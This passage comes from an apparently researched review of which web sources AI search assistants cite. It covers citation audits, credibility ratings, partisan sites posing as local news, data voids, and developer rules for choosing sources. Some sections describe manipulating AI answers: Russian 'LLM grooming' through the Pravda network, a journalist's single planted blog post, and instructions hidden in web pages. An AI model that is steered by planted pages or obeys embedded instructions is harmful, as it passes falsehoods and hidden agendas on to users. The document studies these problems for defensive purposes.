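The two findings are compatible because news makes up a small part of what these systems cite. In Yang's data, the 1,795 news outlets averaged 18 citations each, while the other 81,738 domains, which account for most of the variety, averaged four. Someone who asks about many subjects may therefore see a lot of unfamiliar sites and still get most of their news from a few outlets. Earlier audits had found the same concentration of news in ordinary search, so Yang's study doesn't show that AI increased it.

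OpenAI's models had the most concentrated news citations, with 22.8% going to Reuters, 12.2% to the Associated Press and 7.0% to the *Financial Times*. All three are OpenAI publishing partners, which could explain their share, but so could their fame and the amount of original reporting the two news agencies produce.

Models from different providers cite different mixes of news outlets, even though they ranked outlets in much the same order in the label swaps by Khan and colleagues. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of news sources, Yang found similarities of 0.82 to 0.99 between models from the same provider, but only 0.11 to 0.58 between models from different ones. This suggests that the models' own preferences only partly explain which outlets they cite. Search indexes, publishing agreements and product design probably account for much of the gap between providers.

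### The political lean of cited news

Yang classified outlets by their audience, using data on the news sites that registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter. Left-leaning outlets received 26.3% of the news citations from Google's models, 23.6% from Perplexity's and 14.5% from OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets received 0.8%, 1.2% and 0.3%. Nearly all the rest went to outlets in the centre. The leftward lean remained after Yang adjusted for the question's topic and purpose, the user's country and other factors.

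Part of OpenAI's 14.5 percentage points for left-leaning sites comes from how the scores work. They count *El País*, *Le Monde* and the Russian site RBC as left-leaning because the Americans who share them are mostly Democrats. Those three sites account for about four of the points, which may reflect American readers of foreign news more than the sites' politics.

The ordinary search engines also lean left. In the table above, all eight systems have a negative average, and the AI systems fall between Google and Bing or just beyond Bing. Label swaps showed that outlet names can push a model's choices to the left, but much of the lean could already be in the search results the model receives.

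Users' ratings give developers little reason to change which news outlets their systems cite. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user preferred one of them. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets predicted the user's choice, but the length of the answer did. Preference training on such ratings would probably affect the length of a model's answers more than its choice of sources.

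### Page features that predict a citation

AI systems are more likely to cite a site that ranks high in ordinary search. When Zhang and colleagues found the same domain in an AI answer and in ordinary results for the same query, it was in first place more often than in any other position, 23% of the time on Bing and 15% on Google. If rank made no difference, it would be first roughly 10% of the time.

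The researchers also compared random samples of 10,000 pages from the AI systems and from the ordinary engines. Pages from the AI systems were easier to read, requiring about 14.6 years of schooling instead of 18.2. Their code was slightly more structured, averaging seven tags that mark parts of the page, such as a header or an article, compared with six.

These differences are reliable but small. For any reading-ease cut-off, the shares of the two groups below it differ by less than 10 percentage points. A publisher shouldn't expect much from simplifying its sentences or tidying its code.

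Zhang and colleagues then trained a program to distinguish domains cited only by AI systems from domains that appeared only in ordinary search results. The most useful features were the site's popularity, its number of outgoing links and whether its address ended in .com. Sites cited only by the AI systems tended to have fewer visitors and more links to outside pages.

However, the program wasn't very accurate. AI-only domains made up about 60% of the two groups combined, so always guessing "AI" would be right that often. The program was right about 66% of the time, assuming the test data had the same mix, which fits the published scores. Most of the difference between the two groups must therefore come from something these features don't capture, such as how well a page fits the query.

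The comparison also has the wrong baseline for measuring a model's preferences, because it sets pages that AI systems cited against pages that ordinary search engines displayed. Researchers would need to compare the pages a model cited with those it received but did not cite.

### Changes during 2025 and 2026

Most data on recent changes comes from marketing firms. According to Relevant Audience, the analytics firm Similarweb estimates that the share of ChatGPT's answers with citations rose from 1.3% in June 2025 to 6.8% in May 2026. Within that period, seoClarity recorded a sharp drop in ChatGPT's citations starting in March and a recovery in May.

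The mix of sites has also changed. Semrush found that ChatGPT's citations of Reddit and Wikipedia fell sharply in mid-September 2025, though they remained its two most-cited sites. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported newer Ahrefs figures in which government health sites, research sites and regulators had climbed the ranking of sites that ChatGPT cites in the United States, while sites that publish explainers had fallen.

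The patient asking about semaglutide could therefore see the drug's official label instead of a summary of it. But a higher rank doesn't show how much a site's share grew, or whether the answers reflect what the site says. ChatGPT also didn't search for most of its answers to people without an account, so few of them would see the improvement.

Other counts from the following month partly fit this shift. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less*, reports Semrush's finding that Google's AI cited social media more often and ChatGPT cited it less, with YouTube leading in AI Overviews and Reddit in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's citations of some major news publishers fell by as much as 90% while their Google rankings held steady, according to Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*. The cause is therefore more likely to be a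 change in ChatGPT than a sudden decline in the publishers' pages.

Ahrefs, Semrush and seoClarity sell search-marketing tools, which look more valuable if citations seem important and changeable. That doesn't make their counts wrong, but counts from different firms conflict. Goodie, a marketing firm, found that YouTube overtook Reddit as the leading social source between September and November 2025. Tinuiti's *AI Citation Trends Report* found that Reddit's share grew by at least 73% from October to January, and that Reddit led the social platforms by January.

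Even one company's ranking can change a lot in a month. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) describes Ahrefs' list for that month. Since October, citations of the second-place site had fallen by 32%, citations of the fourth-place site had risen by 55%, and nine of the 50 sites were new to the list. Wikipedia came first with 10.1% of the citations that went to these 50 sites, so its share of all ChatGPT citations is lower.

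Some of this movement is chance. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same moment, the two source lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.78 for ordinary Google, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. In *How Stable Are AI Citations?*, Makosiewicz and Guan (2026) followed about 37,500 citations in five AI tools for 20 days. Depending on the tool, 50% to 83% of the citations were gone the next day, but about three quarters of those came back during the study. A site may therefore drop out of an answer by chance, so a change is weak evidence about a system unless it lasts for weeks and appears across many questions.

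### Index, question or model

A site's citation count depends on how often the search engine returns the site and how often the model cites it when it does:

citations = number of questions × share for which the site is retrieved × share of those in which the model cites it

Suppose a health portal comes up for 60 of 100 questions and the model cites it for 30 of them, while a regulator's site comes up for 10 and the model cites it for nine. The portal gets more than three times as many citations, although the model is much more likely to cite the regulator's site when it comes up. A researcher without the list of retrieved pages would see only the citation counts. The model's choice among retrieved pages can matter a great deal, since Ahrefs found in a study of 1.4 million prompts that ChatGPT cited only about half of the pages it retrieved.

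Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, although each appeared for at least 20 queries in both ordinary Google and AI Overviews. All 21 had used a Google setting that keeps their pages out of Gemini's sources, so a citation count alone could have wrongly suggested that Gemini rated them as unreliable. The setting isn't supposed to affect AI Overviews, but sites that used it were also cited there less often than similar sites that didn't, and nobody has established why.

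The choice of questions can be just as misleading. PPC Land reports that in a study Semrush conducted with LinkedIn, LinkedIn was the second most-cited site, ahead of Wikipedia and every major news publisher. The 325,000 prompts concentrated on technology, business services, finance and industry, where a professional network is more useful than it would be for medicine or history.

Cited sources also contribute unequally to an answer. Huang and colleagues compared the text of the AI summaries with the pages they cited. Wikipedia's content made up more of the summaries than its share of the sources would suggest, while social media and forums contributed up to 22 percentage points less. Counting every link equally would therefore understate Wikipedia's influence and overstate Reddit's.

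## How often deployed systems cite unreliable, partisan or planted pages

Citation counts show which sites an assistant favours, but judging whether those sites deserve trust requires a rating of each one. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) rated the sites cited on topics prone to misinformation by four assistants: ChatGPT with GPT-4o, ChatGPT with GPT-5, Perplexity, and Alibaba's Qwen Chat.

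The researchers chose 100 claims that fact-checking organisations had examined, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters in various countries. One claim was that Switzerland pays people 200 francs for reporting neighbours who heat their homes above 19°C. They gave each assistant every claim in six wordings, three written as if by a fact-checker who wanted to verify the claim and three as if by a believer who wanted to confirm it.

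The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 domains, and the researchers added categories for other sites. They counted government and research sites as credible, for example, and social media as mixed. They then calculated two rates:

credibility rate = sources rated "very high", "high" or "mostly factual" / all classified sources

non-credibility rate = sources rated "low", "very low" or "satire" / all classified sources

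If an answer cites eight good sources, one mixed source and one poor one, its credibility rate is 80% and its non-credibility rate is 10%.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility rate | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Non-credibility rate | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| – health | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| – climate change | 3.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
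| – US politics | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| – local matters | 1.3% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| – war in Ukraine | 4.6% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| – user checking the claim | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| – user believing the claim | 2.7% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Average sources per answer | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Answers citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

Perplexity had the best overall figures. GPT-5 had the lowest credibility rate, although only 2% of its sources were in the lowest group. Most of the gap comes from sources in between, and the paper is unclear about whether these include unrated sites. The text excludes them, but the formula scores them the same as mixed sites. If the formula is right, an assistant that cites many little-known sites would get a lower credibility rate even if all of them were reliable.

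How often the four assistants cited non-credible sources depended more on the topic than on the user's attitude, and the differences between believers and fact-checkers were small enough to be due to chance. In answers about the war, the assistants cited disinformation sites about 130 times in total, and roughly three quarters of those citations were to outlets tied to Russian propaganda.

GPT-5 automatically switched to longer reasoning before answering in 58 of its 600 conversations. Its credibility rate was 86% in those conversations and 70% in the rest. Longer reasoning may have helped, but GPT-5 may also have used it more often for questions with better sources.

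Even a small share of unreliable sources can affect many answers. About 2% of GPT-4o's sources were unreliable, but it cited so many sources that 14% of its answers included a disinformation site. Qwen Chat rarely cited unreliable sites, but when it did, those sites supported about 60% of the factual statements in the answer.

These figures include answers that cite a propaganda page only to reject it. The questions were also about claims that somebody had already checked, and about 89% of ChatGPT's answers cited at least one fact-checking site. The results are therefore weak evidence about subjects that have no fact-checking page.

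### Partisan sites that look like local news

Some political groups run websites that resemble local newspapers. Ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how often chatbots cited these sites. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve of these sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text itself.

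ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 71% of its answers, followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54% each), Claude (50%), Gemini (42%), Meta AI (38%) and Grok (29%). Each percentage is based on 24 answers, so its margin of error is roughly 20 points. ChatGPT's rate is reliably higher than Grok's, but the order of the other five could be due to chance.

Perplexity had the most reliable sources in the study by Vykopal and colleagues, yet it cited partisan sites in more than half of its answers here. One possible reason is that these sites can be very new. The Alaska Independent, which covers the state's Senate race, registered its website on May 30, 2026, so lists of site ratings may not have included it yet. American Independent Media is behind that site, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Alaska Independent's name could also be confused with that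 of the Juneau Independent, which reported on both sites' backers and has no connection to either.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The gap doesn't necessarily reflect political bias in the chatbots, since the left-leaning networks published much more often during the period, according to NewsGuard.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and a finding that chatbots don't label partisan sources makes the extension look more useful.

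However, the US public broadcaster NPR found something similar a month later. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited a network of these sites in 19 responses about competitive House races, around half of those tested. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories on the site were about McCann, and NPR couldn't find out who ran it.

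A site that covers only one candidate can't show that his plan is more detailed than his rivals'. To make that comparison, ChatGPT would have needed to look up the other candidates' plans too. A partisan page can still be accurate, and a candidate's supporters may describe his plans in more detail than anyone else does.

In NPR's story *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so these citations are avoidable. The difference could come from Google's search ranking as easily as from its models.

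### Subjects with few good pages

In January 2026, the Guardian tested GPT-5.2, then ChatGPT's latest model, on more than a dozen questions. The model cited Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by Grok, nine times. The questions covered salaries in the Basij, an Iranian paramilitary force, and the life of the historian Richard Evans, among other subjects, according to *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, Ammon News' reprint of the Guardian's article. ChatGPT didn't cite Grokipedia when the Guardian asked it to repeat misinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, media bias against Donald Trump, or HIV/AIDS.

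A likely explanation is that a search engine returns its best matches even when none is good. Thousands of news reports and official documents about January 6 could fill the top ten places, but far fewer English-language pages discuss Basij salaries, so Grokipedia is more likely to appear there. It also costs little to add articles on obscure subjects to an encyclopedia written by a model. Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void, a term Golebiewski and boyd applied to search engines in a 2019 report.

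The poor page then ranks high because it matches the query, and there may be no better page to contradict it. The agent could reply that it found no good source, but the models that Schuster and colleagues tested rarely did so, even when that was the best answer.

The Guardian's test only partly supports this explanation. Its questions about the famous subjects asked directly for misinformation, which may have made ChatGPT more cautious regardless of how many good pages existed. A fairer comparison would ask neutral questions about both famous and obscure subjects. ChatGPT also repeated details about Evans that the Guardian had debunked, so some good coverage existed in that case.

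The patient who asks whether she must stay on semaglutide is asking about a well-covered topic, and health had some of the lowest non-credibility rates in the table above. But if she asks whether a particular supplement keeps weight off after she stops the drug, the only page that mentions both products may belong to the supplement's seller.

### State propaganda, by design or by default

Governments also publish pages that chatbots may cite. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a report in which NewsGuard argued that Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly. This tactic, known as LLM grooming, could put false stories into a model's training data or into a chatbot's search results.

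NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that a later NewsGuard audit found chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian lookalikes. An article in Lawfare argues more broadly that state outlets imitate legitimate media and optimise their pages for search engines, often mainly to get false claims into AI models.

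In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether data voids could explain the citations instead. On one day in April 2025, they ran 13 prompts on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from the United Kingdom and Switzerland, four times in each country, which produced 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, and three were about false claims that major media had widely debunked.

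Alyukov and colleagues found that only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Twenty of those citations came from prompts based on obscure stories and 14 from NewsGuard's prompts, which the researchers also considered highly specific. They reasoned that successful grooming would affect all kinds of questions, and concluded that data voids were the better explanation. They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

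Their reasoning works better for training data than for search. A planted page will rarely outrank hundreds of news reports on a famous subject, so a campaign aimed at search results would succeed mainly where good pages are scarce, which is the pattern they found. They accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but note that the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the same stories. Mass publication would still fill some gaps by chance. Both explanations can therefore be true, since a chatbot can find a propagandist's page because few other pages compete with it.

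Neither explains most of the false answers in this test. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim, so the other 17 must have had another basis, such as other websites or the model's training. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. The test's 13 prompts are too narrow a sample to generalise to other subjects.

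A newer test gives more favourable results and compares chatbots with ordinary search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint experiment with NewsGuard on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. For each story, the testers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time on average. Compared with ordinary search results, the chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, but Bing's usually didn't.

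In most cases, the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results linked to them, which suggests that many of these citations originate with the search engine. Claude cited such sources more often in answers that failed. The sources may have caused the failures, or they may be more common on questions with few good sources. In a working paper that NPR also describes, Morgan Wack found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

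Whole languages can have similar gaps. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles, found that state media supply up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A user who asks a question in such a language may therefore get more government material than one who asks it in English.

Content that impersonates a well-known outlet can also mislead a chatbot. Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. A search of *Le Point*'s own site could have shown that it never published the story. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

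### Pages written for AI systems to find

One person can plant a false claim in AI search results without the backing of a government or a large network. A BBC journalist published a single blog post claiming that he was a world champion at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's AI search features were repeating the false claim as fact, according to Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles*.

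The journalist also created a data void by inventing a subject. No one else had written about his title, so no page contradicted it. A careful agent would have looked for a contest organiser or a news report and found neither.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) examines deliberate attempts to fill such a gap. A business could use the same approach to promote a product that no independent reviewer has tested. The hot-dog post and the controlled tests in which agents accepted false documents show that one page can be enough, but not how often this happens to ordinary users.

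### Why low averages and alarming audits can both be right

Suppose an assistant answers a million questions and cites ten pages in each answer. Good pages are plentiful for 99% of the questions, and only 0.5% of the answers to those questions cite an unreliable page. The other 1% of questions are about subjects with few good pages, and half of the answers to them cite an unreliable page.

| Questions | Number | Answers citing one unreliable page | Share of answers |
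|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered subjects | 990,000 | 4,950 | 0.5% |
| Poorly covered subjects | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 9,950 | 1.0% |

Three studies of the same assistant could report very different rates and all be correct. An auditor who tests only poorly covered subjects would report 50%, a researcher who samples ordinary questions would find 1%, and one who counts citations instead of answers would find 0.1%.

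The overall rate depends heavily on how often people ask about poorly covered subjects. If those made up 5% of questions instead of 1%, about 3% of all answers would cite an unreliable page. A Google spokesperson called the questions in NPR's propaganda test "rare", but the statement NPR quoted included no figure. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would help show how common such questions are.

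Vykopal and colleagues found that 2% of ChatGPT's sources were sites with poor factual records. NewsGuard's election audit found that 48% of answers cited partisan sites, which may still be accurate. Both tests used difficult questions, so the choice of questions explains only part of the gap. The figures also differ because one is a share of sources and the other a share of answers, and because the tests looked for different kinds of sites.

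A broad definition of failure also raises the rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error. So around 60% of the failing answers failed only on bias or sources, which are harder to judge objectively.

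Published audits can also go out of date quickly because companies respond to them. After NPR shared the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped generating summaries for them, and Google said some of its answers had changed too. Repeating the same questions could therefore show an improvement that doesn't extend to other questions.

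## Written rules for choosing sources

A written rule, unlike a correction made after an audit, can cover questions that no auditor has asked. AI companies publish some of the rules they want their models to follow, including guidance on sources, most of it general.

### What the developers have written

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then those from users. Text from a web page has no authority by default, so the model should ignore an instruction on a page to recommend a product. The ranking covers only instructions, so the model needs some other rule to judge a page that simply reports a false trial result.

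The closest thing to such a rule in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) is a passage on objectivity. For factual questions, models should use "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When there are several perspectives, models should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

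The passage doesn't define "reliable" or specify what to do when acceptance and evidence conflict, for example when a strong new trial contradicts an official body. The wording on scientific support favours the trial, but it doesn't specify how strong a single trial must be to outweigh a guideline.

Another passage, on fairness, describes what amounts to a label swap. A user asks the model to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student called Mike, then the same proof by Maria, and the model should give both the same score. The principle is to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. It would apply directly to the political arguments in Loi's experiment, but less well to claims the model can't check, where the publisher's name may be relevant.

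OpenAI's rules also say that if a user asks for a critique of the company for not releasing all its models openly, the model should write one. But a model could do that and still prefer OpenAI's own blog to an outside tester's report when someone asks whose model is safest. The example tests whether a model is willing to criticise OpenAI, which is easier to observe than whether it chooses sources even-handedly.

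On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A search agent that relied on a snippet could meet that standard by telling the user it hadn't opened the page.

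The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This would matter for source choice, because an example that favours a regulator over an anonymous post about a drug's approved dose teaches little when almost any rule would give the same answer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

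Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Guidance about character can apply to unforeseen situations, but it gives outsiders less to check, because two honest and careful people may choose different sources.

xAI's instructions were more specific. For controversial questions, the system prompt that Willison obtained from Grok 4 asked for "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders", which an outsider could compare with the model's search log. It also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are "well substantiated".

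The prompt's warning about biased viewpoints covers only the media, although a stakeholder's press release is usually at least as biased as a newspaper column. xAI added the call for "independent analysis" after the Musk searches. That instruction makes sense for a question about whom to support, but on most factual questions a model has to rely on other people's work, and the instruction doesn't help it decide whose work to trust.

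### A list of approved sites

Different kinds of rule are easiest to compare on a single question. Suppose the patient taking semaglutide now has normal blood sugar and asks whether she can stop. In this made-up case, a search could find four pages:

- A guideline from 2023 advises patients to stay on the drug.
- A randomised trial from 2026 found that 30% of patients who reduced their dose gradually still had normal blood sugar a year after stopping.
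- An online clinic cites the trial, wrongly says that most patients can stop, and sells a plan for doing so.
- On a forum, former users describe intense hunger in the weeks after their last dose.

A good answer would give the guideline's advice and the trial's result, explain that the guideline is older than the trial, mention the hunger, and tell her to speak to her doctor before changing her dose.

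The simplest rule is to use only sites on an approved list. If the list contains only regulators and health agencies, the agent finds the guideline and never sees the clinic's false claim. But it also misses the trial and the forum, so the patient doesn't learn that some people managed to stop or what stopping felt like. Adding a large database of medical papers would bring in the trial, but also every weak study in the database, because the agent can use any page on an approved site.

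A list of approved sites is easy to enforce and check. It also works against sellers who imitate the look of a medical page, since imitation doesn't get a site onto the list. The main drawback is that an agent limited to the list can't answer questions the approved sites don't cover.

### An approved archive against the open web

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off at Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union in Icelandic. The service receives government money but is editorially independent. The university was preparing to relaunch it before a referendum scheduled for August 29, 2026, on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU.

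The service had no users yet, so the researchers had a model write 287 questions on themes from the public debate. Google's Gemini models answered each question twice, once from an archive of about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved, and once by running their own searches on the open web. Over about eight weeks, five experts made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They scored each answer on seven criteria and separately flagged any source they considered unfit.

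The experts flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged archive articles far less often, and only for being out of date. But the web-search mode answered more questions. When the archive didn't cover a question, the model usually responded that it had no answer instead of inventing one.

The archive's age probably exaggerates the loss of coverage. Its articles date from 2011 to 2013 and had not been updated since, so they couldn't describe events in 2026. An approved collection with current articles would have answered more questions, though somebody would have to pay people to write and check them.

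Part of the gain in trust comes from the design, since editors had already vetted the archive. The 35% figure could arise even if far fewer than a third of the web sources were bad. If every answer cited five sources and each independently had an 8% chance of being unfit, 34% of the answers would contain at least one unfit source.

Readers would have had trouble identifying those answers. Among the web-search answers, neither fluency nor relevance to the question predicted whether the sources were sound. Much of the quality difference between the two modes also disappeared once the researchers set aside whether an answer addressed the question at all. A service that checks only its answers could therefore miss the problem with its sources.

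The web-search mode also left out good sources. None of its 287 answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. Putting a site on an approved list won't help if the search engine never returns its pages.

The web-search mode had a list of preferred sites, but only as advice in the model's instructions. In a separate test, adding the list raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. The list came from a doctoral student's referendum fact-checking project, which rates websites by confidence level. Strictly enforcing the list would have given one outside project a great deal of influence over what a public service could cite before a national vote.

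A service could instead use its archive where that covers the question, search the web for the rest, and tell the reader which it used. It would also need to check dates, because a 2013 article can match a question closely but give an outdated answer.

### Ratings, criteria and personal preferences

Another kind of rule lets the agent search the whole web but shows an outside credibility rating beside each source. In the semaglutide case, a poor rating could warn the patient about the clinic. But if the answer already says that most patients can stop, the rating casts doubt on the claim without giving her the correct figure. Ratings also describe a site's general record, so a hospital could sell the same plan and make the same mistake but still have an excellent rating.

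Many sites would have no rating. Over 90% of the domains cited in Yang's study would be unrated even if they included every domain that Media Bias/Fact Check covers, although the rated ones probably receive a much larger share of the citations. A patient who treated a missing rating as a bad sign would distrust many small clinics, charities and university departments for no good reason.

General criteria that the agent applies case by case can distinguish between pages on the same site. Goldman's five kinds of evidence are one set of such criteria. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers eight that are easier to measure, including relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness, clarity, and authority and accountability. The paper applies them to 3,996 sources that AI systems and Google Search returned for 100 queries.

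With such criteria, an agent could reject the clinic's claim as inaccurate but keep the trial it cites, and use the forum for experiences but not for success rates. Of the four kinds of rule, only this one could produce the good answer by itself, but it depends heavily on the agent's judgement. For example, the clinic's page might score best on clarity, because selling a plan requires clear writing.

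The ranking also depends on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose an agent gives the guideline five points for authority and two for freshness, and the trial three for authority and five for freshness. With equal weights, the trial scores higher, eight points to seven. If authority counts double, the guideline scores higher, 12 to 11. Both sets of weights are defensible, so a rule that only names the criteria doesn't determine which source ranks first. In this case, the agent shouldn't choose between them, because the patient needs to know about both.

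Finally, the user can set the preferences. A patient who asks for clinical trials and her own country's guidelines would get most of the good answer. A nurse might want full papers, while someone with little time might want one official page. Einarsson and colleagues mention letting users choose sites as a lighter alternative to having an AI provider decide which sources are trustworthy.

The weakness is that people can choose badly. If the patient asks for pages by a wellness author who sells the plan, the agent will find confident support for stopping. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, users can customise the viewpoint of an answer, but by default a model shouldn't change its stance on a factual question just to agree with them. An agent could follow both rules by searching the author's site as requested and then reporting that the trial doesn't support the author's claim.

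It is riskier for an agent to act on a preference it has inferred than on one the user has stated. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the 2026 Model Spec has new guidance against overgeneralising from memories and earlier conversations. A saved note that the patient enjoys the author's recipes is no reason for the agent to prefer the author as a source on stopping a diabetes drug.

### Whether to favour institutions

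A practical argument for favouring institutions is that a search agent spends seconds on each page and can't repeat the work of a health agency, which employs people who read whole trials. The agency also has procedures for correcting mistakes and a reputation to lose. Einarsson and colleagues make a similar argument for mainstream news outlets, which are bound by editorial standards and whose role includes covering the different sides of an issue, while blogs and partisan sites more often exist to express a position. They add that a small country's press is more fragile and easier for a few actors to dominate, so it matters more which outlets a public service cites.

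One objection is that people with power or money can capture an institution, and state propaganda outlets are institutions too. The Icelandic referendum is a milder example. The government had proposed the vote, so a rule to prefer official sources would have favoured ministries with a stake in the debate. Nothing in the evaluation suggests that the government interfered with Evrópuvefur. But the evaluation's researchers are wary of having a public body restrict which sources a system may use, because that also puts open access to information at risk.

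Institutions can also be slow to update what they publish, as in the PayPal search and the Evrópuvefur archive. In the semaglutide case, the guideline predates the trial, so its omission of the trial couldn't have been a rejection. An agent has good reason to defer to an institution's assessment of the evidence the institution examined, but much less reason to assume that the institution disagrees with later evidence it hasn't addressed.

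Favouring institutions can also lead an agent to overlook people with first-hand knowledge. Former users of a drug may describe an effect on forums that the trial didn't measure, and an agent that excludes forums will miss their descriptions. Such posts can show that the effect happens, but an agent that counts them as if they were trial results will get its frequency wrong, because people who had a hard time are probably more likely to write about it.

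These objections are better reasons to allow exceptions than to drop the preference. An agent can start with the responsible institution and turn to another source when it can state a reason, such as newer evidence, a conflict of interest, or a question outside the institution's field, but not because a rival page sounds confident.

### Balance between sides

xAI's instruction to represent all parties reflects a different ideal. If an agent presents each side's best sources, users can form their own opinions, and the developer has less power to steer them. Balance also offers some protection against a model's hidden preferences. An agent that favours left-leaning or right-leaning outlets would at least have to show the user something from the other group.

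The usual objection to balancing sources is that it misleads when the evidence strongly favors one side. If 19 good studies found that a drug was safe and one found that it wasn't, an answer that cited one study for each side would make the evidence look evenly split. Counting parties instead of sides doesn't solve this, because the number of parties isn't evidence either. A company that funded three patient groups would be represented four times in the answer.

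To avoid this, OpenAI's 2025 text calls for giving views attention in proportion to their support and warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing perspective. Measuring support partly by "acceptance" creates another problem, because a claim that many sites have copied can look widely accepted.

OpenAI usefully separates questions of fact from questions of value. How EU membership would change Iceland's fishing rules is mostly a factual question, and the agent should follow the evidence. Whether Iceland should accept those changes depends on what its people value, so the agent should present the main positions without choosing one. The patient's question also has both parts. The trial estimates her chance of keeping normal blood sugar, but only she can decide whether that chance is worth the hunger and the risk.

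An agent can present a balance of views without finding equally good sources for each one. For example, it can cite a campaign group to show what the group believes, and still rely on official trade figures to check the group's claims about fish exports.

### What a testable rule has to state

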